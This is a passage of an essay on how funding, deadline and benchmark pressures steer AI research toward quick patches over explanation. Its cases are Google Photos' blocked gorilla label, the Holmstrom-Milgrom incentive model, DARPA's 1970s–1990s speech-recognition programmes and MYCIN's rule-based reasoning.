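# How funding and deadline pressure shift AI research from understanding toward patching

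## Understanding, patching and the incentives that favour each

Artificial intelligence research has two overlapping aims, building useful machines and finding out why they behave as they do. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of US government support for computing, similarly distinguishes scientists, who want to know what underlies intelligence, from engineering-minded researchers, who want a working system and will borrow from any field to build one. Both groups need money, and funders usually want results by a deadline. Critics have complained since the 1970s that this pressure pushes AI researchers toward quick repairs and away from explanation. One could reply that the repairs were the better way to make progress, or that the explanations were too hard to find.

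A patch is a change that removes a fault or raises a score without explaining why the fault occurred. Understanding is an explanation of why a system behaves as it does that also predicts its behaviour in untried cases. After a patch, engineers can predict that one known fault will not return under the conditions they checked, while understanding lets them predict where the next fault is likely to appear.

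### The missing gorillas

In May 2015 Google released its Photos app, which used image-recognition software to sort users' pictures by what was in them. By the start of July Jacky Alciné, a Black software developer in New York, had found that it filed pictures of him and a friend under "gorillas". The BBC's *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder* quotes the company as "appalled and genuinely sorry". Google promised immediate action and longer-term work on better recognition of dark-skinned faces. The immediate action was to remove the label, "for the time being" according to ANSA's *Google apologises for tagging black people as 'gorillas'* (2015).

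Google's temporary block lasted for years. In 2018 Wired ran 40,000 photos through Google Photos, and Gizmodo's report on the test listed four words that Google had blocked: "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey". Searching for "zoo", "jungle" or "baboon" still brought up pictures of the animals. In May 2023 the New York Times repeated the test with 44 images. PetaPixel's *Google’s Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023) reports that the app found cats and kangaroos but no gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys. If both reports are right, "baboon" worked in 2018 but had stopped working by 2023, so the block may have grown. Apple's photo app failed in the same way, except that it could find the word "gorilla" printed on a roll of Gorilla Tape.

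The Markup, an investigative news outlet, wrote that Google had "only patched over the problem", which is accurate by the definition above. Removing the label guaranteed that no user would see the word again, but it didn't explain why the classifier had confused people with apes or show whether it would make a similar mistake with another label. PetaPixel reports that Google gave a partial explanation, blaming too few photos of Black people in its training data. If that was the cause, adding such photos should make the error go away. But Yonatan Zunger, Google's chief social architect, said at the time that the app had labelled people of all races as dogs, which a shortage of Black faces doesn't explain. With the label switched off, outsiders couldn't test this, and Gizmodo complained in 2018 that nobody outside the company knew whether the software had become any better at telling people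 from animals.

In 2020 the research group AlgorithmWatch found that a Google image-labelling service had labelled a dark-skinned hand holding an infrared thermometer a "gun", as it recalls in *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes*. The earlier error may or may not have had the same cause, but someone who understood it could have said in advance whether to expect this one.

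*A Contextual Approach to Technological Understanding and Its Assessment* (2025), a paper in the philosophy of science, proposes measuring how well someone understands a device by asking what-if questions, such as what would happen in different circumstances or if the designer changed a part. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reaches a compatible view from the study of neural networks. If the goal is only to explain one fixed behaviour of one system at one moment, many different causal explanations will work. That is rarely the only goal, and an explanation is most useful when it predicts what the system will do in new circumstances.

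One example from machine learning meets this standard. Theorists proved that a network with infinitely wide layers learns in an especially simple way, following a linear approximation fixed at the start of training. No real network is infinitely wide, but Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) points out in *Position* that the theorem suggests real networks should visibly track the linear approximation early in training, more closely the wider they are, and later drift away from it. Lee and colleagues made that comparison on image classifiers in 2019 and saw the early agreement. The same article also criticises theory that stops at the theorem. A proof about idealised networks that yields no prediction for a real one doesn't count as understanding in the sense used here, however deep the mathematics.

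### Where the pressure comes from

When a grant runs out, researchers apply for the next one with whatever results they have. In AI those results are mostly conference papers, and *The AI Conference Peer Review Crisis Demands Author Feedback and Reviewer Rewards* (2025) describes a cycle in which winning and keeping funding often requires publishing frequently at the top venues. Government programmes also set milestones. The main American funder of early AI was DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency. According to the National Research council, after Lawrence Roberts took over its computing office in 1969, funding for the leading university laboratories did not fall by much, but demand grew for interim reports and tangible results. A programme might also end in a demonstration that the next round of funding depended on.

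Conferences set fixed submission dates, and the number of papers competing for places is growing quickly. ICLR, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, received 19,525 valid submissions for 2026. The number will probably exceed 60,000 for 2027, according to *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026), and the organisers have capped each author at 20 papers. The 2025 article on the peer review crisis found that on average 17% of the top 20 research keywords at a major AI conference change from one year to the next, so a two-year project may be finished after interest in its topic has faded. Deadlines penalise any slow work, whether explanation or engineering, and patches benefit because they are usually quick.

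Benchmark rankings affect the choice between understanding and patching more directly. A benchmark is a standard set of test questions or images with a score attached, and a leaderboard is a public ranking of those scores. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reports that the justification for a new method now largely depends on beating the best previous score. Diaz-Rodriguez grants that this approach shows where and how well a method performs. But a higher score is compatible with almost any explanation of its cause, particularly when the model, the data and the amount of computing all changed at once. Researchers can often publish a higher score without explaining it, but have more trouble publishing an explanation alone, because reviewers tend to take scale and complexity as signs of depth, and a small experiment that isolates one mechanism can look slight beside a large system.

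At companies, release dates add to the pressure to patch. Once a firm has announced a launch, suppressing a fault that its engineers can't explain is nearly always easier in the short term than delaying the product.

### Why paying for results changes which results people seek

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom make the standard argument that rewarding measurable work can harm work that can't be measured. They begin with a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected this to make teachers work harder, while opponents expected teachers to stop encouraging curiosity and good writing so they could drill whatever the test covered.

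In the model an employer pays a worker who divides effort among several tasks. The employer can't observe the effort itself, only a noisy measure of some of what it produces, and pays a fixed sum plus a bonus proportional to that measure. The worker chooses the effort that gives the best return after subtracting its personal cost. Knowing this, the employer picks the bonus rate. Take two tasks, of which only the first is measurable. The best bonus rate, provided the worker does some of each, is then

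α = (B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are what a little more effort on each task is worth to the employer. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how steeply the marginal cost of each kind of effort rises as the worker does more of it, and C₁₂ measures how much effort on one task raises the marginal cost of effort on the other. The denominator reduces the bonus when the worker dislikes risk (r) or the measure is noisy (σ²). The argument depends mainly on the numerator. If the two tasks compete for the same hours, C₁₂ is positive, and the more the unmeasured task matters, the lower the bonus for the measured one should be. The bonus can fall to zero or below even when the measure is perfectly accurate. If doing one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the bonus should go up.

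Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that a flat fee can work better than a bonus for the measurable part of a job, even if the worker is indifferent to risk. Suppose a homeowner can check whether a contractor finishes on time but can't measure attention to detail, and the job is worthless without it. If the contractor finds an hour on either equally hard, any bonus for punctuality, however small, will lead the contractor to put all their effort into punctuality and none into detail. A contractor on a flat fee, who is willing to do a certain amount of work anyway, has no reason to prefer either task and will divide the time as the homeowner asks.

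The model applies only partly to research. Researchers do have to divide their time, since a month spent raising a score can't be spent finding out why it moves, and many would work on a problem they liked without a bonus. But the model also assumes that the job is worthless without the unmeasured part, whereas plenty of AI systems that nobody can explain are valuable. The case for paying no bonus at all therefore doesn't carry over. A milder claim does: rewards for measurable output will pull effort away from explanation unless the two help each other. The model also has a single employer who knows what the unmeasured work is worth and designs the contract accordingly, and research funding has nobody in that position. The supporting evidence in the 1991 article comes from trades such as electronics sales, where difficulty in measuring what each salesperson sold was the best predictor that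 a firm would keep an in-house sales force instead of using outside agents.

*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the argument to AI research and adds reviewers to it. In its model, authors choose between work designed for acceptance and exploratory work, while reviewers choose between checking papers carefully and judging them by signals of merit that are quick to assess. Work designed for acceptance takes less effort to produce, so there is more of it to review. The heavier load makes reviewers more inclined to rely on quick signals, which gives authors less reason to explore.

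Under some conditions, the model has two stable states, one with exploration and careful review and one with neither. A community in the second state tends to stay there, because reviewers don't notice when a single author starts exploring, and a single reviewer who starts reviewing carefully just has more work. Temporary support can produce a lasting recovery only if it is large enough to move the community across the boundary between the two states. Liu and colleagues chose their numerical inputs for illustration and offer the model as a warning about a mechanism. The effect of competition on research quality has to be measured separately.

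### A worked example, and three ways to explain a patch

Suppose, for illustration, that a patch takes 3 months, succeeds with probability 0.8 and is worth 1 unit of whatever the funder values. In 24 months a group can attempt eight patches, for an expected value of 8 × 0.8 = 6.4. A theory project takes 24 months, succeeds with probability 0.4 and is worth 20 units, for an expected value of 0.4 × 20 = 8. A funder who cares only about expected value should back the theory project.

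A review at month 12 that counts only delivered results would favour the patching group. By then, that group has made four attempts and expects 3.2 units, with a 1 in 625 chance (0.2⁴) that all four failed. The theory group has nothing to show, as everyone knew it would. A group that sees the review coming will choose patches, even if its members and its funder agree that the theory is the better bet. Dropping the review doesn't remove the problem entirely, because the theory group still has a 60% chance of having nothing at month 24, and a researcher whose job depends on having something to show may not accept that risk.

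This is the incentive explanation, that AI researchers patch because funders, reviewers or employers reward quick visible results. But researchers can also choose patching without any distortion. If the theory's chance of success is below 0.32, its expected value falls below 6.4 and patching is the better choice. This is the difficulty explanation, that researchers dropped theory because it was making too little progress, whatever the incentives. Patching is also better if the theory's chance stays at 0.4 but each patch is worth more than 1.25, perhaps because the fixes work on many problems besides the first. Eight patches are then worth more than 8. This is the effectiveness explanation, that the engineering route prevailed because it worked better.

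Incentives, the effectiveness of patching and the difficulty of theory could each explain why researchers produce patches, and the three look alike from outside. Telling them apart requires evidence of what happens when one factor changes and the others stay the same. The best evidence for incentives would come from two comparable groups with the same problem and tools, one on short-term funding and the other on long-term funding. If only the group with long-term funding pursues theory, incentives explain the difference. Records showing that managers cancelled a project while its predictions were still coming true would be weaker evidence. The effectiveness explanation gains support if researchers under no pressure also choose engineering, and if the fixes keep working on tasks they weren't designed for. Evidence of difficulty would be theorists with plenty of time and money who still get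 stuck, or who produce theorems that fail on real systems. Diaz-Rodriguez's complaint that theorems about idealised networks rarely yield observable predictions for real ones is some evidence of this kind.

The explanations can also be connected. A funder may shorten its reviews because theory has disappointed it, in which case the difficulty of theory produced the incentive. In practice, a theory's 0.4 chance of success and its value of 20 would be guesses, often made by people who want the grant, so a sceptical funder may be sensible to ask for early results.

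Google's block on the gorilla label shows how hard it can be to tell whether a company chose a patch for its effectiveness, the difficulty of a real fix, or incentives. The company told the New York Times that the benefit of labelling apes and monkeys "does not outweigh the risk of harm". Google may have kept the block because it works, since it prevents the insulting label completely and only slightly inconveniences the few people who search their photos for gorillas. Difficulty could also explain the choice, since no image classifier is free of errors and a single repeat would have been a scandal. So could incentives, because nobody at Google stood to gain much by restoring the search, and whoever restored it would have been blamed for the next mistake. Apple appears to have made the same choice, so the reasoning wasn't unique to the company that had been embarrassed, but this doesn't show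 which explanation is right.

Whatever the reason for the following eight years, removing the label in July 2015 was surely correct. The label was insulting, and people should not have had to wait for an investigation of the cause. An emergency patch still allows a later explanation. Sometimes the patch even helps, and the neural-network researcher Yann LeCun has argued that invention usually comes before the theory that explains it. In the invented numbers, suppose the group learns enough from one patch, whether or not it succeeds, to raise the theory's chance of success from 0.4 to 0.5. Doing the patch first then yields 0.8 + 10 = 10.8 over 27 months, compared with 8.8 for doing the theory first. In this situation, Holmstrom and Milgrom's C₁₂ is negative, and paying for patches is good policy.

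Some patches, though, provide no information about what caused an error, such as a filter that deletes a word after the classifier has finished. If Google had added many more photographs of dark-skinned people to its training data and tested the classifier again, with the label hidden from users, the result would have been evidence for or against its own explanation of the error. Google may well have run such a test, but these press reports contain no mention of one.

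## Speech recognition under DARPA, 1971 to 1996

### Pierce's objections

John Pierce, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, argued twice in the 1960s that sponsors were wasting money on machines for handling human language. He first did so as chair of ALPAC, the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee, which reported in 1966 on a decade of government-funded machine translation. According to Hutchins's *ALPAC* (1996), the committee began with two acceptable reasons for paying for such research: the field was intellectually challenging and relevant to the sponsor's mission, or it clearly promised cheaper or better translation soon. It then judged machine translation on the second reason alone. The case was poor by that test. One government translation service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month, while unedited machine output was slow to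 read and sometimes wrong.

ALPAC's remedy was itself short-term. It wanted translation money spent "hardheadedly toward important, realistic, and relatively short-range goals", and it concluded that machine-aided translation most needed "good engineering". But the report also included a statement from Pierce to the president of the National Academy of Sciences, recommending that the National Science Foundation fund computational linguistics, as distinct from machine translation. He wanted this research done on a fairly large scale because experiments with miniature models of language had misled people before. According to Hutchins, the report ended substantial American funding of machine translation for about twenty years, though a few projects continued into the 1970s.

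Pierce's second attack was a 1969 letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*, "Whither Speech Recognition?" He argued that listeners hear surprisingly little of what others say and fill in the rest from what they know. On a noisy train, for example, a native English speaker can follow a conversation that a fluent foreigner can't. A machine that could transcribe anything would therefore need a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language. He was harsher about the field's methods, complaining that researchers built elaborate systems that did very little or failed for obscure reasons. "No simple, clear, sure knowledge is gained," he wrote, and he called the work "an experience, not an experiment". In this report's terms, he was accusing the field of producing neither understanding nor working patches.

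As a result, Bell Laboratories stopped its speech recognition research. Furui (2015) recalls in *Whither Speech Recognition?* that the laboratory resumed this work some years later, after Fumitada Itakura arrived on secondment from the Japanese telephone company NTT.

### The thousand-word target

In 1971 Lawrence Roberts, who ran DARPA's computing office, started the Speech Understanding Research programme against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee that Pierce chaired. The National Research Council reports that Roberts wanted a machine that could understand 10,000 words spoken by anyone. His advisers, including the AI pioneer Allen Newell, persuaded him to settle for 1,000 words, a limited number of speakers, a quiet room and a restricted subject. Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years and intended to pay for another five. The main contractors were Carnegie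 Mellon University, SRI, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, the System Development Corporation (SDC) and the engineering firm Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN).

The advisers set targets for a system to be ready in 1976. It had to accept connected speech, without pauses between words, and misunderstand fewer than 10% of sentences. It could take a few times as long as the speech itself on a machine running 100 million instructions per second, or about 300 million instructions for each second of speech. The advisers gave it only "a moderate chance of success". They also allowed an artificial grammar and some tuning to each speaker, so a system could meet every target without being usable for ordinary conversation.

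### How Hearsay-II and Harpy worked

Carnegie Mellon entered two very different systems in 1976. (One was Hearsay-II, as the university's papers show, although the National Research Council lists its predecessor, Hearsay-I.) Both entries answered spoken questions about a collection of computer science abstracts, with a vocabulary of 1,011 words.

Hearsay-II divided speech recognition among about a dozen independent programs called knowledge sources, each of which handled one part of the problem, such as sounds, syllables or grammar. The programs communicated only through a shared database called the blackboard. Each checked it for entries it could use and added its own hypotheses. The blackboard had levels running from short segments of sound up through syllables and words to phrases, and every hypothesis carried a time span and a credibility rating from 0 to 100. At each step, a scheduler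 estimated which waiting program would help most and ran it.

*The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* (Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues) traces how the system processed the question "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?", which took 2.25 seconds to say. The first program cut the sound into segments and compared each with 98 stored speech sounds. Two more programs grouped the segments into syllable types and looked up words containing them. This produced 90 candidate words, of which only four were right: "are", "by", "and" and "Feldman". Another program joined neighbouring candidates into short sequences as possible starting points. The best two were "are" at the beginning of the question, rated 97, and "and Feldman" at the end, rated 90. The program also proposed "eight" and "Shaw and Marvin", both wrong.

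Hearsay-II then tried to extend these fragments. The grammar allowed 292 different words after "are", and a comparison with the sound eliminated 277 of them. Of the rest, "Reddy", the surname of the project's leader, had the highest rating, 85, while the correct word, "any", got 65. The scheduler then moved to the other end of the question, where the grammar allowed 100 words before "and Feldman" and "Feigenbaum" matched the sound best. The system added "by" and then "any" to the front of this phrase, and merged it with "are any", which was already on the blackboard, to form a complete sentence. It checked some rivals, including one beginning "Are Reddy cited by", found nothing better and stopped. The evidence from the rest of the sentence outweighed the evidence for "Reddy", so nobody had to write a special rule to reject it.

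Harpy, which Bruce Lowerre built for his doctorate, did most of its computation before receiving any speech. A compiler took the same grammar, replaced each word with a small graph of its possible pronunciations, and applied rules for how sounds change where two words meet. This produced a single network of 15,000 nodes and took 13 hours of computing. Each path from start to finish represented one way of pronouncing one permitted sentence, so Harpy recognised speech by finding the path that best matched the sound.

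Harpy read the sound segments from left to right. If m(i, j) is how well segment i matches node j, the best score for a path reaching that node is

Sᵢ(j) = m(i, j) + max Sᵢ₋₁(k)

where k runs over the nodes that lead to j. After each segment Harpy discarded every path whose score fell more than a set amount below the best one. If the best path had 200 points and the margin was 15, say, anything under 185 went. This is beam search. When the sound was ambiguous many paths stayed close to the leader and the search slowed down, and when one path was clearly ahead it sped up. Typically Harpy had to match only about 3% of the network. It never went back to reconsider a path, so it could lose the right answer for good, but the margin was wide enough that a few badly matching segments wouldn't usually eliminate it.

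### The 1976 results and the end of the programme

Erman and colleagues reprint the best available comparison of the final systems. The branching factor is the average number of words the grammar allows at each point, so a higher number means a harder task.

| System | Branching factor | Speakers tested | Sentences misunderstood | Million instructions per second of speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 target | not set | many | under 10% | about 300 |
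| Harpy | 33 | 5 | 5% | 28 |
| Hearsay-II | 33 and 46 | 1 | 9% and 26% | about 85 |
| SDC's system | 105 | 1 | 76% | 92 |
| BBN's HWIM | 196 | 3 | 56% | 500 |

Harpy met the target for accuracy and beat the one for speed by a factor of about ten. It is less clear how far Harpy beat the other systems, though its advantage in speed is harder to dismiss than its advantage in accuracy. BBN's system, Hear What I Mean, had to choose among six times as many words at each point. Hearsay-II was tested on only 22 sentences from one man, so its 9% error rate represents two mistakes, and chance could easily explain the gap in accuracy between it and Harpy on the simpler grammar. In *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, Reddy reports a higher error rate for Hearsay-II, 16%, on about 100 sentences from its own training data.

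Reddy called the programme one of the few five-year predictions in AI to come true on time and within budget, but some of DARPA's research managers thought it had failed. Nobody had settled in 1971 exactly how to run the final tests, and the National Research Council describes a dispute over how the contractors had handled them. DARPA ended the programme without paying for the second five years. J.C.R. Licklider had founded DARPA's computing office and sat on the advisory board. He later said that the project had met its main objectives but "that wasn't enough to save it", because it hadn't produced a conspicuously good device to show people. Congress was also asking, after the Mansfield Amendment, what AI research did for the military.

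Other observers took the cancellation as a warning against setting short-term milestones for an immature field. This is a version of the incentive explanation, and the evidence for it is mixed. DARPA stopped funding the work after the best system had passed its test, which suggests that it wanted a product more than an understanding of what had worked. But the decision ended support for both Harpy and Hearsay-II, so DARPA wasn't choosing a quick fix over a slower theory.

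The deadline itself probably did more to favour Harpy. Carnegie Mellon assembled Hearsay-II's final set of knowledge sources in August 1976, a month before the tests, whereas Lowerre had fixed Harpy's structure earlier and had time to tune it. Reddy thought it would take many more years of intensive research to find out what Hearsay-II could do. Active development of the speech system stopped that December, but researchers had already begun to use blackboards for other problems, such as interpreting images and working out protein structures.

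Marvin Denicoff of the Office of Naval Research persuaded DARPA to fund a study of what each site had accomplished and where it had failed. The study's reports appeared in 1979 and 1980, too late to be used in the programme, which had already ended.

### Why Harpy did better

Harpy came out of an attempt to understand why some design choices worked better than others. Lowerre's thesis, *The Harpy speech recognition system* (1976), presents it as the result of a systematic analysis of which choices had mattered in two earlier Carnegie Mellon systems. It would therefore be too simple to say that theorists at several laboratories tried to give computers a knowledge of language and an engineer beat them with a big table and a fast search.

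The first of these, Hearsay-I (1972), kept its knowledge in separate procedures and followed up the most promising guess. By Reddy's figures, it got 69% of sentences wrong across a range of tasks, though only 21% on a chess task for which it had been carefully trained. The second, James Baker's Dragon (1974), put all its knowledge into one network, with a probability attached to each step between states, and searched all the paths. Its error rate was lower, at 51%, but it ran five to ten times slower.

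Lowerre analyzed the two systems to find which features produced the accuracy and which slowed recognition. He kept Dragon's single network and its method of postponing decisions. He dropped the transition probabilities, replaced the exhaustive search with the beam search, and divided the sound into segments so that the program no longer had to update every hundredth of a second. The resulting system was both accurate and fast, as his analysis had implied it could be.

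Reddy described this as a deliberate strategy. He counted 10 to 15 major decisions in designing a speech system, each with 3 to 10 reasonable options, which he estimated left between a million and a hundred million possible designs. The choices affected one another, so nobody could test one without a complete system around it. His group therefore built several rough "throw-away" systems, each neglecting some parts of the problem to learn about another. Pierce had complained that speech researchers had experiences when they should have had experiments. Reddy's strategy seems a fair answer to him, at least for the design of recognisers, though it taught the group much less about how people understand speech.

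Erman and colleagues, who had built the losing system, Hearsay-II, gave three reasons for Harpy's better accuracy. Harpy was efficient enough to keep considering doubtful paths for longer. Its builders had debugged and tuned it far more than anyone had tuned Hearsay-II, partly because each test run took little computing. It also had better phonetic rules for how sounds change between words, so in this respect the supposedly brute-force system contained more linguistic theory than its rival. Erman and colleagues saw no reason in principle why Hearsay-II couldn't have used the same rules.

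Work on Hearsay-II also produced understanding. When its builders replaced the scheduler with a version that ran every available program in turn, the error rate rose from 29% to 48%. In another experiment, the error rate was 33% when the system grew phrases from the most credible fragments anywhere in the sentence, and 53% when it worked from left to right. SRI and BBN had found instead that some left-to-right methods did better. Erman and colleagues traced the conflict to the starting fragments. SRI and BBN had started from single words, whose ratings were unreliable, while Hearsay-II normally started from sequences of words. When Hearsay-II started from single words, growing phrases from the most credible ones worked badly there too. This explanation accounted for the other groups' results and held up in the builders' own system, which is close to what Pierce had said the field lacked.

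Their forecast was less accurate. They expected that designers would struggle to fit more complex kinds of knowledge into a single network like Harpy's as tasks got harder, but the most successful later products relied on statistics. James and Janet Baker took their approach to IBM in 1975, where their program needed about an hour to decode one sentence. They left in 1979, impatient with IBM's reluctance to develop simpler systems that it could sell sooner, and founded Dragon Systems in 1982. In 1997 the company released a dictation program that handled continuous speech with a vocabulary of 23,000 words. Frederick Jelinek, who is remembered for joking that his recogniser improved every time he fired a linguist, led a group at IBM that also worked on statistical methods through these years.

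This history supports the effectiveness explanation. IBM's researchers chose statistical methods too, although they had no DARPA milestone to meet and, by the Bakers' account, IBM was in no hurry to sell anything. The methods also kept working on vocabularies far larger than the original one. Every company faces some commercial pressure, so the comparison isn't clean, but it's hard to argue that DARPA's deadlines alone pushed the field toward statistics.

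### Charles Wayne's shared evaluations

DARPA resumed funding speech recognition research in the mid-1980s. The National Research Council dates the return of large-scale funding to 1984, as part of a wider computing programme, while other histories date the restart to 1986. The dates may differ because the earlier one counts from the first contracts and the later one from when DARPA began running them in a new way.

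Charles Wayne, a DARPA programme manager, was largely responsible for the new approach. He made funding depend on shared evaluation, a contest in which a neutral body scores all groups on the same task and data. The National Bureau of Standards, later renamed the National Institute of Standards and Technology, ran the tests. After the quarrel over the 1976 results, DARPA's managers and the researchers agreed on the methods and criteria in advance.

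Many researchers disliked the idea, grumbling that it was like being back in first grade, with someone telling them exactly what to do and then testing them over and over. But Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, maintain that no other kind of programme could have won funding in America at the time. Pierce had accused the field of living on glamour and deceit, and a score from an outside body was hard to fake. The scores also let a programme manager show falling error rates to the people who controlled the budget. A group could prove that its recogniser had improved even if it couldn't yet explain why it worked, and a sponsor who had been through the argument over the 1976 tests probably valued that proof more than a theory.

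Researchers soon found the scores useful too. People who had objected to two tests a year began testing their own systems every hour, because they could now measure the effect of each small change. Groups with no DARPA contract joined in, including AT&T, Cambridge University and the French laboratory LIMSI. The National Research Council credits the evaluations with quickly spreading the best techniques to every participant and then into products. A system descended from the DARPA work gave stock quotes by telephone for the brokerage Charles Schwab and could recognise the names of 13,000 securities.

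By the mid-1990s researchers were testing recognisers on collections of speech with vocabularies of more than 65,000 words, including some recordings of spontaneous conversation. Lippmann (1997), in *Speech recognition by machines and humans*, compared machines with people on six such collections and found that the machines often made more than ten times as many errors as people, even on clear recordings of text read aloud. Pierce had been too pessimistic about limited applications, but his point about how much knowledge listeners bring to a conversation had held up reasonably well.

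Word error rate, which became the standard measure, also differed from the measure used in the 1976 tests. It counts every wrong word, while the 1976 tests counted a sentence as correct if the system understood the request. Late in 1976, Hearsay-II misunderstood 9% of sentences but got at least one word wrong in 19%. According to an article in the online magazine of AAAI, the main American AI society, a system with 15% of words wrong may serve its users perfectly well, because many of the errors are trivial, such as "uh" for "a". A researcher trying to lower the score would still have reason to fix those errors.

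### Did the evaluations narrow the field?

The National Research Council praises the evaluations for spreading good techniques but adds that they "may also have narrowed the scope of approaches taken". If every group adopts last year's winning method, few are left working on anything else. Critics saw this as part of a wider retreat by DARPA from basic research.

The best-known statement of the problem is "Towards increasing speech recognition error rates", which Hervé Bourlard, Hynek Hermansky and Nelson Morgan published in 1996. The title was partly serious. Researchers had by then spent years tuning the leading recognisers, adjusting each component to suit the others. A new component is unlikely to fit the rest, so almost any really different idea will raise the error rate at first. Researchers who pursue only changes that lower it will end up with the best version of the system they already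 have, even if a better kind of system exists.

Suppose a tuned recogniser gets 10% of words wrong. Adding a new way of analysing the sound to the same system raises this to 12%, but two years of adjustment would bring it down to 7%. The new method loses at the next annual evaluation, and its inventors have to justify continuing. The better method may disappear even though the test is accurate and the researchers are honest.

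The argument for tolerating worse scores is weakened by the fact that bad ideas raise the error rate too. A funder can't tell from a higher error rate which losing methods deserve two more years. Funders who tolerate worse scores therefore need more explanation from the inventors of why their method should eventually win, ideally with a prediction that someone can check sooner, such as that it will already do better in noise.

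Speech research at Carnegie Mellon twenty years earlier offers evidence for and against the argument. Erman and colleagues thought Harpy had beaten Hearsay-II partly because it was better tuned, as the argument would predict. But Dragon, a radical departure, made fewer errors than Hearsay-I from the start. It looked worse only on speed, and it remained influential because Lowerre had time to find out why it was slow.

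The field was already narrow before the evaluations, so it is hard to tell whether they narrowed it. In *The Future of Computational Linguistics*, Church and Liberman (2021) describe a series of swings in the wider study of language by computer, from information theory in the 1950s to logic and formal grammar in the 1970s, statistics in the 1990s and neural networks in the 2010s. Very few papers at the field's main conferences were statistical in 1990, but nearly all were ten years later. Shared evaluation may have sped up that change, but it can't have caused the earlier uniformity.

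Church had helped to lead the move to statistics but came to think it had gone too far. He wrote that he and his colleagues had only wanted a seat at the table, and ended up leaving little room for anyone else. He and Hestness still think the field is better off with evaluation than it was when the most senior person in the room settled arguments. But they worry that publication now depends on little besides numbers, a pressure that public leaderboards have spread well beyond speech. In 2009 a working group was still collecting ideas that speech researchers had not adequately pursued or funded, hoping to find some that could transform the field (*Research Developments and Directions in Speech Recognition and Understanding, Part 1*, 2009). This shows the worry lasted, though any field could draw up such a list.

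Neural networks are the obvious test of Bourlard, Hermansky and Morgan's argument. Bourlard and Morgan had an interest in the answer, since they were building recognisers that combined neural networks with the prevailing statistical models. Neural networks were popular in the late 1980s but lost ground in the 1990s to statistical methods that were easier to analyse mathematically. They returned after 2006 with better training methods and much faster hardware, and came to dominate speech recognition and most of the rest of AI. Judged only by the long wait, they seem to be a good idea that lost to well-tuned rivals.

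Church and Liberman read the evidence differently and conclude that the recent emphasis on shared benchmarks has been good for neural networks. They report a view among colleagues that the community had been slow to appreciate the networks because it had no way to check whether they were a good idea. Shared benchmarks let researchers judge a method by its results even when nobody could explain why it worked. Yann LeCun, who kept working on neural networks when they were out of fashion, blames the theorists. He says researchers saw that the networks worked but refused to work on them because they couldn't understand why, which he compares to looking for lost car keys under a street light because the light is better there. He also blames slow computers, which made it easy to dismiss ideas that nobody could yet try properly.

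On this evidence, the demand for theory may have held neural networks back at least as much as the demand for low error rates did, and hardware perhaps more than either. But the lack of an explanation causes problems once the systems are in use. Church and Liberman quote speech researchers who in 2019 were working on the reverse problem, turning text into speech. The researchers expected systems trained as a single neural network to make embarrassing mistakes on arbitrary text that would be hard to fix, because there was no separate component to correct.

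## Expert systems: MYCIN's missing reasons and XCON's growing rule base

An expert system is a program that reasons with if-then rules taken from human specialists. If it gives a bad answer, its builders can find the rule responsible and change it. In the 1970s, such programs seemed likely to be both useful and easy to understand. Researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN to advise doctors on infections, and Digital Equipment Corporation used R1, under the name XCON, to work out how to assemble its computers. Both programs worked well, but someone could read every rule in MYCIN without learning why the rules were right, and XCON ended up with so many rules that its maintainers struggled to change them.

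### How MYCIN reached a conclusion

MYCIN used about 450 rules to recommend antibiotics for blood infections and meningitis. Clancey (1982) uses rule 543 as his main example in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*. The rule applies when the patient has meningitis, only circumstantial evidence is available, the infection is bacterial, and the patient is taking corticosteroids. MYCIN then records evidence for the bacteria *E. coli* (0.4), *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (0.2) and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (0.1).

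These numbers are certainty factors, which measure how much the conditions should strengthen belief in the conclusion. According to *Major Lessons from This Work*, the last chapter of the book on MYCIN that Bruce Buchanan and Edward Shortliffe edited in 1984, a positive factor is roughly

(P(h|e) − P(h)) / (1 − P(h))

where P(h) is the probability of the conclusion beforehand and P(h|e) is its probability once the conditions are known to hold. If *E. coli* had a 10% chance to begin with, a factor of 0.4 would close four tenths of the gap to certainty and raise the chance to 46%. The same chapter warns against taking this literally, because the doctors' numbers also reflected how dangerous it would be to leave an organism untreated.

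MYCIN worked backwards from its goal. To decide which bacteria to treat, it collected the rules whose conclusions named bacteria and checked their conditions. If it couldn't settle a condition, it tried other rules that might, and it prompted the user when it ran out of rules.

In one consultation that Clancey reprints, a patient called J. Smith meets the first three conditions of rule 543, and MYCIN must next determine whether the patient is taking steroids. By rule 395, a patient whose immune system isn't suppressed has not received steroids. By rule 343, a patient who isn't a "compromised host", meaning someone with weakened defences, doesn't have a suppressed immune system. MYCIN therefore prompts the user to say whether J. Smith is a compromised host. The user answers no, so the two rules exclude steroids and rule 543 adds nothing to the diagnosis. If J. Smith had been taking steroids,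 MYCIN would have added the evidence for the three bacteria to the evidence from its other rules.

Before answering MYCIN's question about steroids, the user types "WHY" three times. MYCIN shows rules 343, 395 and 543 in turn. It can show that it asks about steroids because of rule 543, but it can't explain what steroids have to do with *E. coli*. Steroids weaken the immune response, so bacteria that normally live in the body can cause an infection.

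Leaving out the reasons did no visible harm to MYCIN's advice. In the last of three evaluations, outside specialists judged the treatments that MYCIN and Stanford doctors and students proposed for a set of hard cases. They disagreed with MYCIN no more often than with Stanford's infectious disease experts.

### The tetracycline rule

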